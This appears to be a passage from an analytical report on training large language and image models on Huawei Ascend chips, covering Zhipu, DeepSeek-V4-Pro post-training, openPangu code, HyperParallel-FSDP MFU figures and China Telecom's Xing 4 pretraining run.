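One report describes Zhipu preparing to train its large models on Chinese chips. 财富号's *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, a commentator's post of 9 November on an investors' website, describes a separate team of more than 150 people working only on this. Its sources are unnamed people said to be close to the project, the website says it hasn't verified the contents, and neither Zhipu nor any established news outlet has confirmed that the team exists. The story is plausible, since rewriting operators and reproducing training accuracy on new chips takes a lot of people. If it is true, Zhipu still considered large-scale training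 on Chinese chips an unsolved problem ten months after GLM-Image.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In June 2026, Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, one of them the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, announced that they had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. DeepSeek wasn't part of the group, which started from the finished model that DeepSeek had published. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GLM-Image. According to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), the cluster had at least 1,000 Huawei chips.

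The group used "full-parameter" post-training, which updates every weight in the network. It could have saved memory, as many teams do, by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a full update of this model needs 25.6 terabytes. 1,000 packages of the 910C have 128 terabytes in total, which leaves plenty of room for the intermediate results, even though these can be very large in a model of this size. The reported scale is therefore believable, and the run shows that Ascend's software could carry out a backward pass through one of the largest open models.

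It is harder to say how well this worked, because Feng's source is a social media post by the Shenzhen government and the article gives no before-and-after test scores, MFU, training time or amount of data. A post-training run can consist of a few hundred updates to a model that already works, so rounding errors have much less time to build up than in pretraining, and a hardware failure loses less work. The result therefore doesn't resolve the doubts raised by DeepSeek's reported failure to train a new model on Ascend in 2025.

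### Training code for openPangu-2.0 and a 505-billion-parameter test

In September 2026, Huawei published the training code for its openPangu-2.0 language models. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) describes two projects for Ascend, one for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning and the other for reinforcement learning. Outsiders have no such training code for GLM-Image, since Zhipu's public repository covered only how to run the model. With the openPangu code and some Ascend servers, an independent team could measure training speed and MFU. TechNode reports no such measurements, and a code release doesn't show how many chips Huawei used or how often its runs failed.

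*HyperParallel-FSDP*, from the same month, gives an actual MFU figure for the 910C. In its test, a 505-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 384 of these chips at 19.1% MFU, processing 421,400 tokens per second. The NPUs spent 65.1% of each step on computation and 31.4% on communication that held up computation, and were idle for the rest. Most of the communication delay came from sending tokens to the right experts, which GLM-Image's dense generator doesn't need to do.

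The test's published averages cover only 21 steps of about 7.5 seconds each, or less than three minutes. At that speed, the cluster would need nine months to process 10 trillion tokens. The test shows that a model of this size runs steadily on Ascend with MindSpore's software, but at an MFU well below the roughly 34% that China Telecom had reported for a dense model on older chips. Mixtures of experts usually have a lower MFU on any hardware, so the difference doesn't mean that the 910C is a worse chip.

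### China Telecom's Xing 4

*TeleChat to Xing4*, a November 2026 report on China Telecom's newest series of language models, provides the strongest evidence of large-scale pretraining on Ascend after GLM-Image. The main model in the series has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. China Telecom pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, in collaboration with Huawei and Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus. The company released the model as Xing4.1-Preview. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the weights are open, and 谭's *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) reports that the company formally launched the model on 4 December.

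The number of chips is unclear because some authors count each of the 910C's two dies as an NPU. China Telecom refers to 8,192 "cards", while 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) relays Huawei's figure of 8,192 "NPUs". If the 8,192 units are dies, the cluster had 4,096 packages and half the peak speed of 8,192 two-die cards.

China Telecom timed several improvements on a smaller cluster of 1,024 NPUs, using examples of 262,144 tokens:

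| Change | Seconds per step before | Seconds per step after |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing each layer's parameters among NPUs instead of using a pipeline | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| Giving each weight matrix's Muon update to a single NPU | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| Choosing more carefully which results to recalculate | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Running part of the backward pass earlier | 28.9 | 24.5 |

In theory, the pipeline in the first row left NPUs idle about 27% of the time. The engineers replaced it by dividing the parameters among the NPUs in each SuperPoD, a group of servers with very fast links, so that every SuperPoD held a full copy. Only gradients then had to cross the slower network between SuperPoDs. The second change removed duplicated work. Muon needs a whole weight matrix at once, but each NPU stores only a slice, so every NPU involved had been assembling the same matrix and doing the same calculation. Now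 one NPU does it and sends the others their slices of the result. The last two rows come from separate tests, so adding their gains together would be wrong.

Some of this continues the work that Huawei described for GLM-Image. Two of the operators listed for one layer appear, from their names, to combine a matrix multiplication with an AllGather or a ReduceScatter, as COC does. The engineers also had to keep the host CPUs from holding up the NPUs, a problem that Huawei had tackled differently for Zhipu. They could choose the network's shape, which Zhipu could not do with its inherited language model. They compared a version with 60 layers to one with 45 wider layers. As in the Pangu Team's simulations, the wider one did better, training about 10% faster.

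China Telecom hasn't published this model's MFU or its number of training tokens, and the step times aren't enough to calculate the MFU. A step of 28.9 seconds with 16 examples is about 142 tokens per second for each NPU, which gives an MFU of about 4% under the 6ND formula. This estimate is far too low because the formula ignores attention, which dominates at this sequence length. In one layer's forward pass, attention and selecting tokens for it took at least 73 of 115 milliseconds.

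Without a token count, it's also unclear whether training Xing 4 took more computation than China Telecom's earlier models. If the company used 10 trillion tokens, as it did for TeleChat2, the 6ND formula gives about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. TeleChat2 took nearly seven times as many, because all of its 115 billion parameters are active for every token. Xing 4 may be an advance more in the type of model than in the amount of computation, since it has the sparse design, very long inputs and agent training that the leading Chinese developers now use.

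The finished model seems competitive with other recent Chinese models. *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (云鹏, 2026) reports that it tied for third place in the November agent ranking of the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE with 96.2 points, behind two models with 96.6, one of which was Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. It also came third in programming. As with GLM-Image, the scores suggest that the training worked, but they don't show how much it cost.

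The documentation of domestic training is firmest for pretraining, although news reports call the whole process domestic. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the post-training software at length but doesn't name the chips it ran on. That software includes Slime, the reinforcement learning framework that Zhipu also used for GLM-5. China Telecom does state that it trained a smaller model in the series, with 29 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend. It is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend, and in late November it livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. The livestream supports the claim that the cluster exists, but viewers can't calculate MFU from it.

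Chi and Xu mention two more large projects without saying whose chips they used. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and ByteDance pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. If Meituan used Ascend chips, its run would be by far the largest known on Ascend. But China has many other chipmakers, so neither project is evidence about Ascend for now.

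### An early step or a modest run

Supporters of domestic computing can point out that Zhipu trained a 9-billion-parameter generator with MindSpore in January, and that by November China Telecom had pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model with the same framework. Huawei had also published training code that others can build on. This suggests that GLM-Image was an early step, and makes it hard to argue that Ascend is suitable only for inference.

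China Telecom had already trained TeleChat2 on Ascend by mid-2025, and Liu and colleagues described the company's next series in December 2025, a month before GLM-Image. Xing 4 grew out of those projects, and China Telecom would very probably have built it even if Zhipu had never used Ascend. GLM-Image did bring Ascend a new kind of customer. Unlike China Telecom, a state-owned operator with a long commitment to Huawei's software, Zhipu is an independent AI developer with its own models and ways of working, and it trained a different type of network on Ascend.

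Zhipu's later choices are the strongest evidence for the skeptical reading, that GLM-Image was a modest run that didn't show frontier-scale training on Ascend to be practical. Zhipu knows better than anyone outside Huawei what training on Ascend was like. If it had gone well enough for the company to move its flagship models to Ascend, its shareholders and the Chinese government would have welcomed the news. Instead, Zhipu has spent 2026 promoting Chinese chips for inference. There could be other reasons for this. Demand for its models grew so fast that it may have needed every domestic chip to serve users, and it may have had enough Nvidia GPUs for training. A technical report on GLM-5.4 that named Ascend as the pretraining hardware would considerably weaken the skeptical reading.

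The skeptical reading concerns whether large-scale training on Ascend is practical, not whether it is possible, and China Telecom's work doesn't refute it. Practicality depends on cost, which the published runs still don't establish. Huawei was a partner in the two largest, the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the pretraining of Xing 4, and neither came with a measured comparison to Nvidia. Few other developers have followed so far. 云鹏 writes that developers have trained only a handful of models of this class from beginning to end on Chinese chips and a Chinese framework.
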